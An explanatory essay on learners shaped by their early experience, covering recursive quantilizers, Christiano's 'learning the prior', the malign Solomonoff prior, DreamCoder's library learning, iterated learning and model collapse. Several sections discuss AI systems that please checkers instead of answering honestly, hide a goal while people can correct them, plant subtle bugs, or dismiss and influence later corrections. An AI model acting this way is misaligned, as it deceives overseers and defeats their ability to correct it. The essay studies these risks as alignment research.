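The proposed answer uses quantilizers, which start from a "safe" distribution of options in which catastrophes are rare. A quantilizer ranks the options with a value function and picks at random from the top fraction q. If one option in 1,000 is catastrophic and q is 10%, the chance of picking a catastrophe is at most one in 100, even if all the catastrophic options rank at the top.

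In the recursive version, each option is a package containing an answer to the user's question, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for q. Each round draws three packages at random, takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the third, and uses them to pick a new package. Many rounds build a tree of learning to learn. If the packages reach a stationary distribution, another round leaves that distribution unchanged, so there is no higher level left to specify.

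Demski's own objection is that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points". Suppose, as a much simplified case, that there are two kinds of package, A and B, and that under the urn's majority rule each new package takes the most common kind among the three drawn. If 60% of packages start as A, 99.8% are A after six rounds, but if 40% start as A, only 0.2% are. Both all-A and all-B are fixed points, so the process ends the regress, but the norms it reaches depend on the start. Jérémy, in a 2021 review that Adam Shimi and Joe Collman endorsed, likewise warns that a level that accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial prior.

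### How a bad start can disappear from view

Demski also describes how a bad first generation could shape all later ones undetected. Suppose most of the first packages are malign and pick successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. The bugs remain after the malign code dies out. People who then penalise malign code achieve nothing, because the stationary distribution no longer contains any. They could penalise the first generation directly, but the system has no higher level from which to generalise that lesson. The only remedy Demski sees is to assign probabilities to stationary distributions, which means treating the first generation as already stationary. Demski calls this "annoyingly non-constructive", because nobody knows how to find these distributions without running code that may be malign.

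In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, published a few weeks later, Demski gives people more control over the start. They supply the first safe distribution and loss function, so their feedback, taken literally, always shapes the first round. In later rounds, the system can work out what they meant. Demski expects the result to depend on how much people teach the system before the rounds begin. With very little teaching, it would probably produce nonsense, and with a moderate amount, it could become capable and malign. With enough, it would become aligned, perhaps always reaching the same result. But people can't supply all their feedback in advance, and a system that has gone through too many rounds on too little teaching may dismiss later corrections as mistakes.

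Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. With q at 10%, each round can multiply the bound on the risk by ten, so the bound on a one-in-a-million risk can reach 100% after six rounds, when it is no longer useful. The total risk could stay small if each round made the system much better at recognising catastrophes, but Demski has no argument that it would improve fast enough. A single poor value function can also spoil every later choice that depends on it. Demski ends up doubting that quantilizers are the right starting point.

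In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah asked why a system should handle feedback at levels where people never give any. Shah argued that training with a crude model of human feedback could still produce a system that interprets people carefully at every level, and preferred methods whose failures people can notice and repair, such as a system that falls back on safe behaviour outside a list of approved situations. Demski replied that the system should generalise from the levels where it does get feedback. Demski added that a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could influence the research meant to correct it. Shah's approach requires less of the starting point than Demski's, but Shah accepts that the system must let people repair it and that the earliest feedback must not teach it to ignore later feedback.

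### Harmful hypotheses in a broad prior

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano regards a wrong prior as a safety problem in its own right. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains his reasoning. People train a neural network on questions whose answers they can check, then ask it questions whose answers they can't. The network might learn to answer accurately, or to give whatever answer would look best to the checkers. Both policies fit the training data, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and Christiano argues that pleasing the checkers may be much simpler. A network might also pursue some unrelated goal and predict well only while people can correct it.

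*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) makes a more extreme argument about algorithmic probability, also called the Solomonoff prior. This prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole worlds. Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules govern a grid of cells, shows how little code a rich world may need. Some of these worlds might contain agents with preferences. If the agents realised that someone was using their world to make predictions, they would have a reason to alter it to influence that person. Their program could predict perfectly until a moment that mattered to them. Until then, no data would count against it, and it would outweigh the correct hypothesis if it were shorter.

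Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, objects that nobody could build a robot that runs the full Solomonoff prior, and that the argument may not apply to approximations. One reply is that a learner limited to programs of a fixed maximum length and running time can still keep the prior's main properties, making only a limited number of mistakes beyond those of any efficient predictor within the same limits. The argument therefore does not depend on infinite computing power. But simulating a world with intelligent agents would probably take far longer than any practical time limit, so Xu's scenario seems remote. Christiano's worry about neural networks is more pressing because it requires only a bias towards answers that look good, not simulated worlds.

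### Learning the human prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposes to replace the network's prior with a human one. Let D be a set of past questions x with known answers y, and D* a set of new questions that may be quite different. Someone who had studied all of D could answer the new questions using human judgement, but D may hold billions of examples. Christiano's procedure instead searches for a text, Z, that contains what such a person would have learned:

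1. Propose a text Z, such as a few pages of assumptions, models and estimates.
2. Ask people how probable they find Z before seeing the data. Call this Prior(Z).
3. Show people questions from D, have them predict the answers on the assumption that Z is true, and train a network f to imitate their predictions.
4. Give Z the score log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over D, and change Z to raise the score.
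5. Have people use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions in D*, and train a network to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose people judge text A to be a hundred times less plausible than text B, but readers of A give each true answer a probability of 0.7, while readers of B give it 0.6. Each question multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.6, so A overtakes B after 30 questions. The procedure still has an unlearned top level, which now consists of people's judgements about which texts are plausible and what follows from them.

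### Objections to learning the prior

Commenters asked whether the imitating network would reintroduce a strange prior of its own. Christiano answered that a network trained on a random sample of a set of questions can be trusted to answer the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo replied with the example of a network trained on N answers and then used for 10N more. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the network has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano conceded that the method limits only average error and that rare failures need another remedy.

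A larger difficulty is that Z may have to be enormous. To compete with a network trained directly on D, it would need to contain about as much knowledge as that network. Christiano first imagined Z as something like a library, with AI systems citing short passages to human judges in a debate, but later became less optimistic and came to expect that Z would have to resemble the weights of a neural network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that searching for such a Z would be close to the problem of interpreting the network itself.

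People would also have to judge the probability of the whole of Z while looking at only a few statements at a time. A thousand independent statements that are each 99% likely have a joint probability of about 1 in 23,000. The statements in a real Z would not be independent, and checking them in pairs would not be enough to determine their joint probability. Take one roll of a four-sided die and three statements about the result: "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Changing the last statement to "1 or 4" leaves the probability of each pair at a quarter but raises the probability of all three from zero to a quarter. A dishonest debater could exploit this to make an impossible Z look plausible. Geoffrey Irving, who had raised the problem of judging a large Z, replied that he saw no way to avoid some simplifying assumption.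 The method would then be safe only if the assumption's errors stayed within known margins, or if the system acted only on knowledge that people could interpret.

The regress also appears in the search for Z. One commenter on Christiano's post asked how a learner whose own prior might be harmful could be used to learn a prior known to be harmless, since it could produce a Z that only looked safe. Shah similarly noted that a system rewarded for generalising as people do will not necessarily do so. It might give human-like answers only as a means to some other goal.

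Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, called a simplified version "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", which still seems fair. There is little sign that researchers have taken up either Christiano's or Demski's proposal since 2025. The latest links listed under Demski's two essays are a comment from July 2023 and a post from February 2024. Wyeth's post continues the debate about harmful hypotheses into 2025, but it concerns whether the danger is real, not how to build a learner that avoids it.

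## The case for entrenchment: learners that build a library of concepts

A learner that builds new concepts out of old ones can also come to depend on its own early experience. Two copies of such a learner could start with the same prior, see the same data and still end up with different concepts.

### Green, grue and past use

Nelson Goodman, the philosopher behind the marble example, introduced the word "entrenchment" in his 1950s book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He asked why we expect emeralds to go on being green. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if we expect emeralds dug up after that date to be grue, we must expect them to be blue.

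Goodman answered that people have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue". He called a predicate with such a record entrenched, and held that when the data fit two predicates, we should project the better entrenched one. On this view, being entrenched is what makes a category right.

This can make the success of "green" look like an accident of language. One reply is that many similar rivals would have failed. Anyone who had used a word meaning "green if examined before 1900 and otherwise blue" would have made wrong predictions about emeralds since 1900, while predictions using "green" stayed correct. A concept may therefore owe its long use to its success, or just to having come first. Researchers can study which it is by rerunning a program that builds its own concepts, which they can't do with the history of a language.

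### How DreamCoder builds its library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns by writing programs. Each task x in its training set X consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. The system has a library L, which at first contains only basic operations, and a neural network Q, which suggests programs to try. It cycles through three phases.

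In the wake phase, it looks for the most probable program ρ for each task:

ρ(x) = argmax over ρ of P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L).

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. For a task like sorting, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 otherwise. P(ρ | L) is the prior, which is higher for programs that are shorter when written with the library. The system tries programs in the order Q ranks them until time runs out, and keeps up to five for each task.

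In the abstraction phase, it holds these programs fixed and looks for a library that makes them shorter:

L = argmax over L of P(L) × the product over all x of [ max over ρ of P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L) ],

where ρ now ranges over different ways of writing the program already found for x. P(L) is lower for larger libraries, so a new routine has to shorten the programs by more than it lengthens the library. Rewriting matters because two programs can share a structure that their code hides. In one example, the system had found a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Among about 10^14 possible rewritings, it found a pair with a common part, which applies any given operation to every item in a list. Programmers know this routine as "map".

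In the dreaming phase, it trains the network:

train Q(ρ | x) to approximate P(ρ | x, L).

Half of the tasks for this training come from X. The system generates the other half by running random programs written with its library, because the 100 to 200 tasks it usually starts with are too few to train a network. The library therefore both sets the prior and supplies half of the problems the network uses to learn to search.

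DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building up a library of routines. It first learned a routine that keeps the items in a list that meet some condition. It used that to write a routine for finding the largest number in a list, which it then used to write one for finding the nth largest. After six cycles, it could sort a list by finding the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This program takes five calls to the library, compared with 32 calls when written in the starting operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find the 32-call version. With the library, the search took less than ten minutes.

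The saving comes from needing fewer calls, even though each call has more options. Suppose a library starts with 20 equally likely operations and grows to 40. There are about 4 × 10^41 sequences of 32 calls to the original 20, but only about 100 million sequences of five calls to the full 40.

### What the library adds

Before any learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that lacked either the abstraction phase or the dreaming phase. Neither version ever solved more than 60% of the held-out tasks in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. Another variant stored whole solutions as new routines without looking for common parts, and it also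 solved fewer tasks than the full system. Across all the domains, systems with deeper libraries, in which routines call other learned routines, tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.79.

How a learner revises its library also affects which concepts it ends up with. The *DreamCoder* paper (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) compares the system with its predecessor, EC2, on 20 introductory programming tasks. Both started with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks with a library of 11 routines, built on two very general ones for taking lists apart and putting them together. EC2, which has a simpler method for finding common parts, built 14 less general routines and could not solve the harder tasks.

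### The arithmetic of a stored routine

Suppose a learner has eight equally likely primitives, meaning operations it can call in one step. Two programs, A and B, each take five calls and both solve the task at hand, so each has a prior of 1 in 8^5, or 1 in 32,768. The learner happens to find A first and stores it as a ninth primitive. A now takes one call and has a prior of 1 in 9. B still takes five calls, so its prior falls to 1 in 9^5, or 1 in 59,049. On every later task that both programs fit, the learner will favour A by 9^4, or 6,561, to 1, although it has seen no evidence against B.

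A learner that counts the size of its library will not store A after one use, but two can be enough. Choosing one of eight primitives takes three bits, so writing A into the library takes about 15 bits. Each later use of A then takes 3.2 bits instead of 15, which saves 11.8. Two uses save more than the 15 bits needed to store A, unless the learner's other programs are so long that choosing among nine entries instead of eight at every call cancels the gain. A coincidence between two early tasks can therefore create the 6,561 to 1 preference.

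The preference is easy to reverse when the data distinguish the programs. If tasks have exact answers, one example that A gets wrong rules it out. If the data are noisy and each observation is twice as probable under B as under A, B overtakes A after 13 observations. But if both programs fit everything in the task, more examples don't change the preference.

Disuse can also weaken the preference. DreamCoder gives each routine a weight and re-estimates the weights as it learns, so a routine it rarely calls becomes less probable. In the example, if A accounted for only one call in a thousand, the learner would still favour it over B by about 33 to 1. The advantage would disappear only if A fell to about one call in 33,000.

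A learner also has to find a better program before it can prefer it, and a large library can make the search harder. Suppose a learner starts with eight primitives, and the right solution to a new task takes eight calls to them and none to the stored routines. There are about 17 million programs of eight calls to the primitives. Ellis and colleagues ran a plain search that tried up to 400 million programs in 24 hours, and at that speed the learner could check all 17 million in about an hour. If it had stored 20 routines and all 28 options were equally likely, there would be about 378 billion programs of eight calls, and checking them would take more than two and a half years. A trained network can shorten the search, but DreamCoder's network learns from programs the system has already found and from problems its library has generated, so it is unlikely to guide the search toward a solution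 unlike either.

The simplest remedy would be to remove routines that have stopped being useful. DreamCoder's abstraction equation allows this in principle, because it maximizes over all possible libraries. In practice, the search Ellis and colleagues describe adds one routine at a time until the score stops rising, then re-estimates the weights. Their main description of the method includes no step for removing routines.

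### When chance breaks a tie

In arithmetic, DreamCoder can write equivalent programs for the same sum. For example, it can write 1 + 1 + 1 as 1 + (1 + 1) or as (1 + 1) + 1. Ellis and colleagues trained several versions of the network and sampled 500 programs from each. One version learned to spread its probability over all the good programs it had seen for a task, and it grouped additions to the right 56% of the time. Another learned to predict only the best program, and it did so 98% of the time. When training started from other random settings, the second version sometimes settled on grouping to the left instead.

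This is a small case of entrenchment, like the urn that adds only balls of the majority colour. Rewarding only the leading option turned a near tie into a firm rule, and chance decided which rule. The rule was also useful, because a network with a fixed convention wastes no time on equivalent programs. The choice of rule does no harm here, since both groupings give the same sum. It would matter if the two programs agreed on every past example but not on future ones, as "green" and "grue" do.

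Chance also seems to affect how much the system learns. Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder five times on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, starting from basic operations on lists and numbers. The best run solved 56, and the average was about 51. The weaker runs might have caught up with more time, so this gap is only suggestive.

### When reuse makes reuse more likely

In DreamCoder, a routine has to pay for its place by making programs shorter. Adaptor grammars, a family of models that researchers have used for language and for concepts, reward past use directly. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, use one to model how people form complex ideas. Their learner keeps a cache of programs. Each time it needs a program, it either builds one or reuses one from the cache, and then adds the result to the cache. The probabilities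 are

build a new program: (α + N × d) / (α + C)

reuse program z: (M − d) / (α + C),

where C is the number of entries in the cache counting repeats, N is the number of different programs among them, and M is the number of times z appears. The designer sets α, which is positive, and d, which lies between 0 and 1. Smaller values mean more reuse.

Take α = 1 and d = 0.5, and suppose the cache contains one program six times, a second three times and a third once. The learner reuses the first with probability 50%, the second with 23% and the third with 5%, and it builds something new with probability 23%. If it reuses the first, that program's probability rises to 54% next time. Once a program is in the cache, its length does not affect how likely the learner is to reuse it.

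This is Pólya's urn with a chance of adding a new colour at each step, and it gives a lasting advantage to whatever comes first. With the same settings, if no data favour any program and every newly built program is different, the first one ends up with 25% of all uses on average, the second with 15% and the third with 10%. The shares settle over the course of a run, at values that vary widely from run to run.

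Data can overcome this advantage, because a learner that uses a likelihood to score programs will reject a cached program that does not fit the data. In practice, how much the order of experience matters depends on how thoroughly the learner searches for alternatives.

### The same evidence in a different order

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 570 people in four online experiments. Participants watched short animations in which a "magic egg", marked with stripes and spots, touched a stick made of segments and changed its length. In the first experiment, the rule was

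new length = stripes × old length − spots.

Participants saw three animations, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and predicted the new length of the stick in eight new cases. They then saw three more animations, with summaries of the first three still on the screen, and repeated both tasks. Each prediction had 17 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

The first two experiments had 165 participants each, and the second swapped the roles of stripes and spots. One group first saw animations with only the multiplying feature, then harder ones with both features. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had the same six examples in front of them. The group that began with the simple cases got 44.7% of its final predictions right, compared with 22.6% for the other group. In the first group, 37.8% of participants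 wrote down the correct rule, compared with 6% in the second.

What people wrote along the way suggests why. In the first group, 79% of those who noticed early that one feature multiplies the length went on to find the full rule. In the group that began with the hard cases, 89% first came up with a complicated idea, such as a separate rule for each animation. After seeing the simple cases, half of these people kept their complicated idea or made it more elaborate.

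A third group saw animations that fitted two rules equally well, to test whether people would favour one of them. They started with the simple cases, but their later animations always had exactly one stripe (or one spot, when the roles were swapped), so the data fitted "stripes × (old length − spots)" as well as the original rule. In this group, 24.5% gave the original rule and only one person gave the alternative, as one would expect if they had kept "stripes × old length" as a unit and subtracted from it.

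The last two experiments, with 120 participants each, weaken this part of the case. Zhao and colleagues reversed the order for some participants, who learned about subtraction first. If people simply reuse what they learn first, these participants should have kept "old length − spots" as a unit and favoured the alternative rule. The share who gave the original rule did fall, from 25.4% to 8.7%, but only five people gave the alternative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people already prefer to combine parts by adding and subtracting, and that some may have reworked the earlier examples in a different order. A built-in bias seems to have limited the effect of learning order.

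### Why a Bayesian model did not show the effect

The order of these six examples should not matter to a Bayesian learner with a fixed set of hypotheses, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same posterior. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with a model that used the same starting concepts but could not store new ones. Unlike the participants, it usually found the true rule after six examples, whichever set came first. Four models based on similarity or regression fitted people's predictions much worse.

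The adaptor grammar on its own reproduced the order effect but overestimated it. It predicted that people who started with the hard cases would learn nothing from the second set, but they improved slightly. The best model combined the grammar's predictions with those of a copy that went through the examples in the opposite order, to represent people who looked back.

This comparison does not show that storing concepts alone produces entrenchment, because the two models also differed in how much they searched. The model without a store drew 100,000 candidate rules, some of them very complex, while the best-fitting adaptor grammar made only two rounds of search in each phase and mostly tried simple combinations. A learner without a store would never have reached the true rule with such a small search, and with a large enough search it reached the rule in either order. The order effect appears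 when a learner searches little and relies on its stored concepts to compensate. The adaptor grammar also keeps at most three rules that work, with their parts, whereas the convergence results for hierarchical Bayesian learners assume that the learner keeps its full posterior.

Each experiment also took only about ten minutes, so they didn't measure how long such an effect lasts. They do show that it can remain even when participants can reread every example whenever they like.

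### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Supporters of library learning can reply that a routine shortens many programs only if the tasks have something in common, so learners that face the same world should end up storing much the same concepts. DreamCoder's results offer some support. Starting from the Lisp operations, it found the two general list routines that programmers had already identified as the most basic of their kind. On the physics problems, it worked out the main operations of vector algebra and then a general form of the inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force. However, the physics problems came from students' revision sheets, so people who already used these concepts had chosen what the system would see.

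*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) tests the idea more directly. It adapts DreamCoder's method to everyday events, each described by a list of facts before and after it happens. For example, "John gave Mary the book" removes the fact that John has the book and adds the fact that Mary has it. The learner starts with four operations, which add a fact, remove one, move one from one person or thing to another, or change a value. Given 500 artificial events, it learned separate operations for giving, moving and telling, which match three of the basic actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed in 1972. It learned the same operations with as few as 50 events and under a range of other settings.

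The starting point still affected the final library, although both learners found the core concepts. When Balogh gave the learner only the operations for adding and removing facts, it ended up with 12 operations and needed 26.4 bits to describe each event. When it started with all four operations, it did slightly worse, ending up with 14 and needing 27.4 bits. The two extra operations were meant to help, but they led the learner to build specialised versions, not all of which shortened the descriptions enough to justify including them.

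Balogh also trained the learner on two collections of real descriptions. ATOMIC contains common-sense knowledge about everyday events, and GLUCOSE contains explanations of events in short stories. Each library could describe every event in the other collection at a cost of less than one extra bit per event, which Balogh takes as a sign that the concepts are universal. The comparison with the starting operations makes this much less impressive:

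| Library | Bits per ATOMIC event | Bits per GLUCOSE event |
|---|---|---|
| Four starting operations | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| Learned from ATOMIC | 35.0 | 33.1 |
| Learned from GLUCOSE | 35.7 | 32.2 |

The concepts learned from GLUCOSE gave no benefit on ATOMIC. The concepts learned from ATOMIC gave about a third of the benefit on GLUCOSE that a library learned from GLUCOSE did. The two libraries share several operations, such as changing what someone feels or knows. But Balogh converted both collections into facts that used relations like "feels" and "knows" before learning began, so some of this overlap was there from the start.

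Even a routine that captures something real may be useful only for the tasks that produced it. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) warns that the routines DreamCoder learns may be overfitted to its training tasks, and proposes also using descriptions in ordinary language to guide learning. Ellis and colleagues say that the training problems should come from one consistent domain. If the easy problems were about lists and the hard ones about graphs, what the system learned from the easy problems would not help with the hard ones. A learner whose tasks change over time cannot rely on that consistency.

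### Pruning and rebuilding

Some later systems can discard concepts. Balogh's learner had 24 operations after five cycles on the artificial events. A final step removed any learned operation that took more space to store than it saved, which left 14 and shortened the total description by 3%. The ten removed operations had therefore looked useful when the learner considered them but turned out not to be. Pruning can also remove concepts that are real but rare. Here it deleted the operation for eating and drinking, although Balogh had included such events when generating the data.

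*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and rebuilds the whole library in every cycle. It uses a language model to write programs, alongside a DreamCoder-style search. A separate program then looks for common parts in the solutions. This program is at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder's version, which makes it practical to start again from the original operations each time. Grand and colleagues report that many routines stay the same from cycle to cycle, but that the system can drop poor ones it found early on. LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder in all three domains tested.

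Rebuilding does not fully undo an early accident, because the system rebuilds from solutions found with the help of earlier libraries. Suppose the learner with eight primitives has stored program A and then meets 20 tasks that either A or B would solve. If it records only its preferred solution, it records A every time. When it clears its library and looks for common parts, it finds A in 20 solutions and B in none, so A comes back. If it had recorded both solutions to every task, the two would be tied again. DreamCoder keeps up to five programs per task and LILO keeps all the solutions it finds, which helps only if the search found B.

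The language model adds another way for early solutions to persist. To solve a new task, LILO prompts the model with the current library, a sample of earlier tasks with their solutions, and a description of the new task, so old solutions serve as examples to follow. The prompt also includes the names of the library's routines. Grand and colleagues found that the model did worse when the routines had only numbers for names, so they had a language model write a name and a short description for each. In one case, it named a routine that matches any of the five vowels, and later descriptions of other routines used that name. A misleading name could presumably spread in the same way, even if the code under it was correct. Any agent that saves working code or instructions and reads them back on later tasks has this problem too.

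A language model also makes the first few discoveries less important, because it already knows many of the concepts that DreamCoder has to discover. A brute-force search for the vowel routine would have to cover 26^5, or about 12 million, combinations of letters, while a model trained on a lot of English needs only a hint. The learner then depends less on early accidents and more on what the language model learned beforehand.

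A learner can find a solution that its current library has made hard to reach by setting the library aside and searching again with its starting operations. This search would take about an hour in the eight-call example, but more than 10^72 years for DreamCoder's sorting program. A learner at that stage therefore cannot check its concepts against every alternative it might have found.

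## The case for drift: learners that train on their own output

A library-building learner that keeps a poor concept still gets new tasks from outside, and some of them may reveal the mistake. A learner in a closed loop trains on its own output, so it has no such check. The best-known theorem supporting drift comes from the study of how languages change.

### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

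People learn their language from others who learned it the same way. Researchers model this as iterated learning, a chain in which each learner sees data from the one before, adopts a hypothesis about the language and produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out how the chain behaves in the long run if all the learners are Bayesian and start with the same prior.

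Suppose each learner samples its hypothesis from its posterior, so that it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior of 60% six times out of ten. Let P(h) be the prior and P(d | h) the probability that a learner with hypothesis h produces data d. If the current learner holds each h with probability P(h), its output is d with probability

P(d) = the sum over h of P(d | h) × P(h).

After seeing d, the next learner adopts h with probability P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d), by Bayes' rule. Averaged over everything it might see, its probability of adopting h is

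the sum over d of P(d) × [ P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d) ] = P(h) × the sum over d of P(d | h) = P(h).

The two P(d) terms cancel, and the last sum is 1 because it covers all the data h could produce. Another round therefore leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior is the chain's stationary distribution. The chain approaches it from any start, as long as learners can sometimes mistake one language for another. The first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior acts in every round.

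For example, suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 0.7 and B has a prior of 0.3. A learner with hypothesis A emits the symbol a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and a learner with B does the reverse. Each learner sees one symbol from the previous learner. After an a, its posterior for A is 0.56/0.62, or 0.90, and after a b it is 0.14/0.38, or 0.37. A learner that follows an A-learner therefore adopts A with probability 0.80, and one that follows a B-learner does so with probability 0.48. If the chain starts with B, the probability of A rises from 0 to 0.48, 0.63, 0.68 and 0.69, and approaches 0.7. Each chain keeps switching between the hypotheses and, in the long run, spends 70% of its time at A.

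More data per learner would slow this down without changing the result. With ten symbols per round, the chain still approaches 0.7, but halving the remaining gap takes about 12 rounds.

The learners in this proof never revise their prior, and the return to the prior happens only when each round starts from the same one. If a single learner instead used its posterior as its next prior and kept treating its own symbols as evidence, it would become entrenched like the self-reinforcing urn, ending up certain of A with probability 0.7 and certain of B with probability 0.3.

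### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

Many learning methods pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that we can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as one of these methods.

In the example, pickers choose A after an a and B after a b, so either hypothesis passes to the next learner with probability 0.8. The chain spends half its time at each hypothesis. Any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, including the example's 0.7, would give the same result.

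Now suppose that each hypothesis emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. Samplers still settle at 0.7. For pickers, the products after a b are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B, so every picker, starting with the first, chooses A whatever it sees.

Ambiguous data can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the two languages agree in half of all situations, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, pickers then choose A 95% of the time in the long run, for any prior on A above 50% and below 95%. Even a prior of 51% is enough, because a picker chooses the language it already favours whenever the data fit both equally well.

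People can drift in a similar way. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment by Griffiths and others in which the first participant saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory. Each later participant did the same with the previous participant's drawing. After nine rounds, the points lay along a rising line, and starting from random points gave the same result. Small neural networks can drift too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of ten networks each, which learned the meanings of quantifiers, words such as "some" or "most". The networks found it easier to learn monotone quantifiers, such as "at least three", which stay true as the number of objects grows. From random starting points, the chain came to produce monotone quantifiers.

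### Refitting a model to its own samples

A learner without any explicit prior can also lose what it learned. In model collapse, the output of a model, or of a series of models, loses variety as training on generated data continues. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) explains this loss for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the biased coin.

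Suppose a model gives red a probability of 0.7. It generates 50 tosses, and we refit it to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the data most probable. We then discard the tosses and repeat. If 33 of the first 50 tosses are red, the new probability is 0.66. On average, 70% will be red, so the expected new value equals the current one. A quantity with this property is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. In any exponential family, maximum likelihood makes certain averages under the model equal the sample averages, so these model averages are martingales.

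A martingale that stays between fixed limits eventually settles. Here it can settle only where new samples cannot change it, which for the coin means all red or all blue. The expected share of red stays at 0.7, so the chance of ending at all red is 0.7. If p is the model's probability of red, p × (1 − p) measures its variety. With M tosses per round, the expected variety falls by a fraction 1/M each round, so with 50 tosses it halves about every 34 rounds.

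When there are many possible outcomes, one that is missing from one round can never return. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. Jangjoo and colleagues show that each outcome's chance of eventually becoming the only one the model produces equals its share of the first sample, so accidents in that sample can become permanent.

Some models collapse only partly. One example is essentially a model of a row of coins, with one parameter for the number of heads and another for how strongly the coins tend to agree. The model can settle on a fixed number of heads, usually close to the number it started with, and still produce every arrangement with that many heads.

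### What a prior or a little outside data changes

Jangjoo and colleagues then allow the learner to use a prior, and to mix outside data into every round. When each round contains many samples, the long-run probability density of the model's parameters is proportional to

p0(θ)^(2u) × exp( −2m × KL(q‖θ) ).

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and p0(θ) is the prior density at θ.
- u is 1 if the learner uses the prior to pick the likeliest parameters, and 0 if it uses maximum likelihood alone.
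- m is the number of outside data points in each round, and q is the distribution they come from.
- KL(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model moves away from the outside source.

If u and m are both zero, the expression is the same for every θ. No probability density can be constant over an unlimited range, so there is no stationary distribution and the model collapses. With a prior and no outside data, the stationary density is proportional to the square of the prior. For example, a bell-curve prior with a variance of 2 gives a long-run variance of 1. The original data eventually has no effect, and the model ends up with an exaggerated version of its prior.

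The formula does not contain M, the number of samples the model generates per round, so one outside data point can be enough however large M is. In the coin example, m outside tosses move the model's probability of red about m/M of the way back to 0.7. Random variation in the model's own tosses adds a variance of p × (1 − p)/M. Raising M weakens both effects equally, so it slows the process without changing the balance between them.

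A model can avoid permanent collapse and still be inaccurate. For the 70% coin, the formula gives a long-run variance of 0.21/(2m + 1) for the model's probability of red. The standard deviation is 0.26 with one outside toss per round, 0.10 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. With one outside toss, the model's probability of red averages 70% but is above 95% about a fifth of the time.

A prior does not always prevent collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues give the example of a Poisson model, which describes counts such as the number of typing errors on a page. Let the prior density of the mean count v be proportional to exp(−λv), which is highest at zero. If the M generated counts add up to S and the m outside counts to T, the new estimate is

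v = (S + T) / (M + m + λ).

Without outside data, T and m are zero. Eventually all M generated counts will be zero, which makes v zero, and a model with a mean of zero can only generate more zeros. The prior also pushes the estimate towards zero. With even one outside count per round, T will at some point be positive and make the estimate positive again. The prior still biases the result, because the long-run average is m/(m + λ) times the true mean. If m and λ are both 1, that average is half the true mean.

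### Reading a language model's prior from a closed loop

If a chain of samplers always returns to its prior, running one should reveal what that prior is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They left the model's weights fixed and passed information only through prompts. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

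In another task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The prediction set the bias of the coin for the next ten tosses. Most of these chains of predictions ended near 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths took this pattern to reflect GPT-4's prior and found it similar to results from people.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a different explanation. A model that repeated the proportion it had just seen would turn the loop into a martingale, which also ends at all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so such a model would reach each extreme about equally often overall and appear to have a U-shaped prior.

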